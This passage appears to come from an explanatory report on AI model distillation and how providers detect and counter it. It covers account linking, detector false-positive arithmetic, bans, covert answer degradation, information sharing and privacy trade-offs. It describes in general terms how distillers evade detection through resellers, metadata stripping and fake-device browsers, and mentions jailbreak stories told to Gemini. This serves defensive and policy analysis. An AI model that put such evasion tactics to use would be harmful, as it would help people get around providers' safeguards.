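Legitimate customers produce some of these signs too. For example, a software company that tests its product every night will use a model at all hours and send it thousands of similar prompts. For this reason, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) cautions that volume alone can't establish malicious activity, and recommends comparing account, payment, network and request records.

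### Linking accounts

A single prompt is even weaker evidence of distillation than volume. The data analyst prompt that Anthropic published became evidence only when variations of it arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all seeking the same narrow ability.

Judging accounts one at a time doesn't work much better if the distiller has enough of them. The average account in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba made about 26 exchanges a day. A limit low enough to stop those accounts would also stop many office workers.

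The provider therefore looks for what the accounts have in common. Suppose 500 accounts each send 26 prompts a day, and five payment cards each pay for 100 of the accounts. The provider can then examine five groups that each send 2,600 prompts a day, instead of 500 accounts that each look harmless. Shared addresses and matching bursts of activity can link accounts in the same way. Anthropic has built classifiers for such patterns and separate tools for finding coordinated accounts.

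Resellers break many of these links. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe aggregators that automatically obscure details of the user. If a provider links accounts by the reseller's address and payment method, it gets one very large group of mostly unrelated customers. Other tools hide the links between accounts that one person controls. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group found hackers using browsers that make each account appear to come from a separate computer.

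Google advises providers to analyse network data associated with aggregators. This can identify a reseller, but not which of its customers is the distiller. To identify the distiller, the provider has to examine the wording and timing of the requests or get the reseller to help.

### A hundred distillers among a million accounts

Distillers are rare among customers, so even an excellent detector will be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Take a provider with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 99% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It then produces

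0.99 × 100 = 99 correct flags and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones.

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, or about 1%. A flag multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a distiller by 0.99/0.01 = 99. But the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they rise only to 1 to 101.

A second, independent signal of equal quality multiplies the odds by 99 again. About 98 distillers and 100 honest customers will set off both signals, so about half of those flagged twice are distillers. A third such signal would bring the share to 99%.

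Real signals overlap, however. The software company's nightly test program makes its account run around the clock, reach its limits quickly and repeat its prompts. Once the provider knows that the account is active around the clock, the repetition adds little evidence of misuse. If half of the honest customers who set off the first signal also set off the second, the provider gets about 5,000 false double flags and 98 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of the double flags are correct. Missed detections overlap too, because a distiller working through a good reseller may avoid several signals at once.

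Combining signals with different causes helps more than adding more measures of heavy use. Payment details and prompt wording are a better pair than volume and hours of activity, although accounts can match on both payment details and wording when a hundred developers at one company share a corporate card and a standard prompt.

State-sponsored hackers are presumably rarer than distillers, so an even larger share of flags would be false. If they held ten of the million accounts, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct for a detector with the same accuracy. An investigator who already knows a group's servers or habits has much better odds, because they can search a few suspicious accounts instead of all of them.

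A detector whose flags are right 1% of the time can still help decide whom to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone automatically. If an analyst needs ten minutes per account, reviewing 10,098 flags takes about 1,700 hours, which is feasible for a large company.

### Bans, identity checks and weaker models

A customer banned by mistake finds out and can complain, which is an advantage over quieter responses, but a distiller finds out too. Anthropic reports that the proxy networks replace each banned account with a new one, and the agencies describe software that switches to another route as soon as a provider blocks one.

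Identity checks make each replacement account harder to get. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it says were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Such checks work less well against a company that uses real people. StepFun allegedly organised its access around pools of its employees' accounts, and employees can pass identity checks with genuine passports. Checks also put off honest customers. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April, described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. She judged that American companies had had "mixed success" against misuse in general.

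When Google finds a state-sponsored hacking group using Gemini, it disables the group's accounts and uses what it learns to train the model to refuse similar requests. Refusals are less suitable against distillation, because the provider wants its model to keep answering the same questions for other users.

The agencies therefore also suggest moving suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them. The distillers keep collecting answers, but their student models learn less from them.

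### Quietly altered answers

A provider can instead keep the same model and change what it returns. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest giving less detailed reasoning, reaching correct information by a different route, and making the style inconsistent. A student model trained to predict its teacher's next token would then spend part of its training on variations that don't teach it any skill. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had already mentioned real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance", though it didn't explain how they work.

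The agencies argue for secrecy because a distiller who knows about the change can switch to another account, while one who doesn't may pay for weeks of poor training data. The Chinese companies' quality checks may still reveal the change, especially if it is large, but a smaller change does less damage to the student model.

The Next Web objected that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake gets worse answers "with no way to know". The engineering firm could be flagged this way if it had an agent checking thousands of valve specifications overnight. With shallower reasoning, the agent might miss that a pressure surge exceeds a valve's rating, and the firm would have no reason to suspect that its provider had changed anything. In the worked example, a provider that acted on the first detector alone would give worse answers to 9,999 honest customers to reach 99 distillers. Requiring two independent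 signals would reduce the number of honest customers affected to about 100.

How sure the provider has to be therefore matters a great deal, but the advice on this is inconsistent. The agencies' executive summary recommends altering answers for "suspected" attempts. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, and CyberInsider both say the recommendation applies to requests judged malicious with high confidence. Help Net Security reports some changes for suspected distillation and others for confirmed cases, but those for suspected cases already include giving less detailed reasoning and secretly switching to a weaker model.

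The advisory partly addresses the objection by recommending that providers tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour, so that published tests don't measure a degraded version by mistake. In February, Anthropic said it wanted safeguards that weaken distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Neither helps the engineering firm if the provider has mistaken it for a distiller. SecureWorld adds that, now the advice is public, any heavy user may reasonably wonder whether the answers it receives have got worse.

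The objection is strongest against shallower reasoning and weaker models, which can make an answer wrong. A provider could defend changes of style or route on less evidence if they leave the answer correct. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which here means adding controlled noise to the model's output. A provider that added this noise for everyone wouldn't have to identify distillers, but every customer would get a somewhat less accurate model.

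### Sharing what each company knows

A distiller who spreads requests over Claude, GPT and Gemini leaves part of the evidence with each company. Some of Anthropic's February attributions relied on what partners had seen, and the company said it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three companies were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023.

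The agencies also want cloud platforms and aggregators to take part, which makes sense because they hold details that providers never receive. Help Net Security lists network addresses, domains, third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns among the information to share. But SecureWorld points out that competing laboratories have no established mechanism for sharing on this scale, and that the advisory doesn't say who should convene it or what legal protection they would have. Aggregators also earn money from the traffic they would have to report.

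Lawfare, a website on national security law and policy, welcomed the speed of the White House's April memorandum but said it was "underwhelmed" by the commitments. A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require assessments of extraction attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, the day before the memorandum.

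MITRE ATLAS gives companies a common vocabulary for sharing information about attacks. It divides attacks into tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group filed account-pooling relay programs under AML.T0008.005, "AI Service Proxies", and the false stories that hackers told Gemini under AML.T0054, "LLM Jailbreak". If another company uses the same codes, an analyst can compare the two sets of cases without first working out what each company means by a proxy. A shared code doesn't show that the cases involve the same attacker, though, since anyone can download a relay program.

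According to SecureWorld, the agencies mapped the distillation campaigns to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks, but found four methods it lacks: getting around regional and subscription limits, routing all requests through a central system, automatically removing metadata, and choosing routes by price. These methods resemble purchasing and logistics more than attacks on a model, which may be why ATLAS had no entry for them.

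### What monitoring costs in privacy

To link accounts, a provider has to keep a record of past prompts. If it deletes every prompt immediately, it can't discover in March that a new account is asking the same questions as fifty accounts it banned in January. But stored prompts include whatever customers typed or pasted, which for the engineering firm means quotations and personnel matters. Someone who broke into the provider's records could read them all.

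Such records can identify individual users. Anthropic used them to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and the same kind of records could identify a journalist or dissident who used Claude.

Providers can reduce the risk by keeping times, volumes and addresses for longer than the text. They can also store a numerical fingerprint of each prompt, which lets software recognise near-copies without keeping the wording, although a fingerprint may still reveal something about the text. Times and volumes are enough to detect a script that runs continuously, but they wouldn't have exposed APT42, whose request for a persona to suit a particular target was suspicious only because of its content.

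The engineering firm faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If it logs every email its assistant retrieves, it creates a second copy of the mailbox, possibly with weaker protection. It can usually trace an injection using the logged sender, message identifier and resulting tool calls, and look up the text in the mailbox if needed.

Companies can share IP addresses and timing patterns without sharing customers' prompts. However, hackers route traffic through household connections, so a warning sent to every provider could wrongly implicate an innocent family.

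### Whether bans and sharing have reduced distillation

Neither the companies nor the agencies have published figures comparing distillation before and after a wave of bans or a sharing agreement. The dates they give aren't encouraging, because they place distillation campaigns after bans had begun. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts suspected of distillation, according to Engadget. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to as late as mid-2025, and the earliest dates they give for the other five companies' campaigns are mid-2025 or later.

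The same is true of public exposure and information sharing. Anthropic publicly named Moonshot AI in February 2026, yet the agencies allege that Moonshot also took significant data from Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. Bloomberg reported the companies' cooperation on 6 April, and the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's operators began on 22 April. It produced more exchanges in six weeks than the three February campaigns combined.

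These dates don't show that the measures failed, because distillation might have grown faster without them, and better monitoring finds more of it. Some measures have also succeeded against particular attempts, as Google's real-time defence did against the campaign of 100,000 prompts. But Google doesn't report whether the same people came back through other accounts.

The price of access through transfer stations is an indirect sign of whether bans and identity checks make accounts scarce. If they did, resellers would have to pay more for replacements and would probably charge more. In September the agencies still described stations that sold access for a fraction of the official price, which suggests that resellers could replace lost accounts cheaply.
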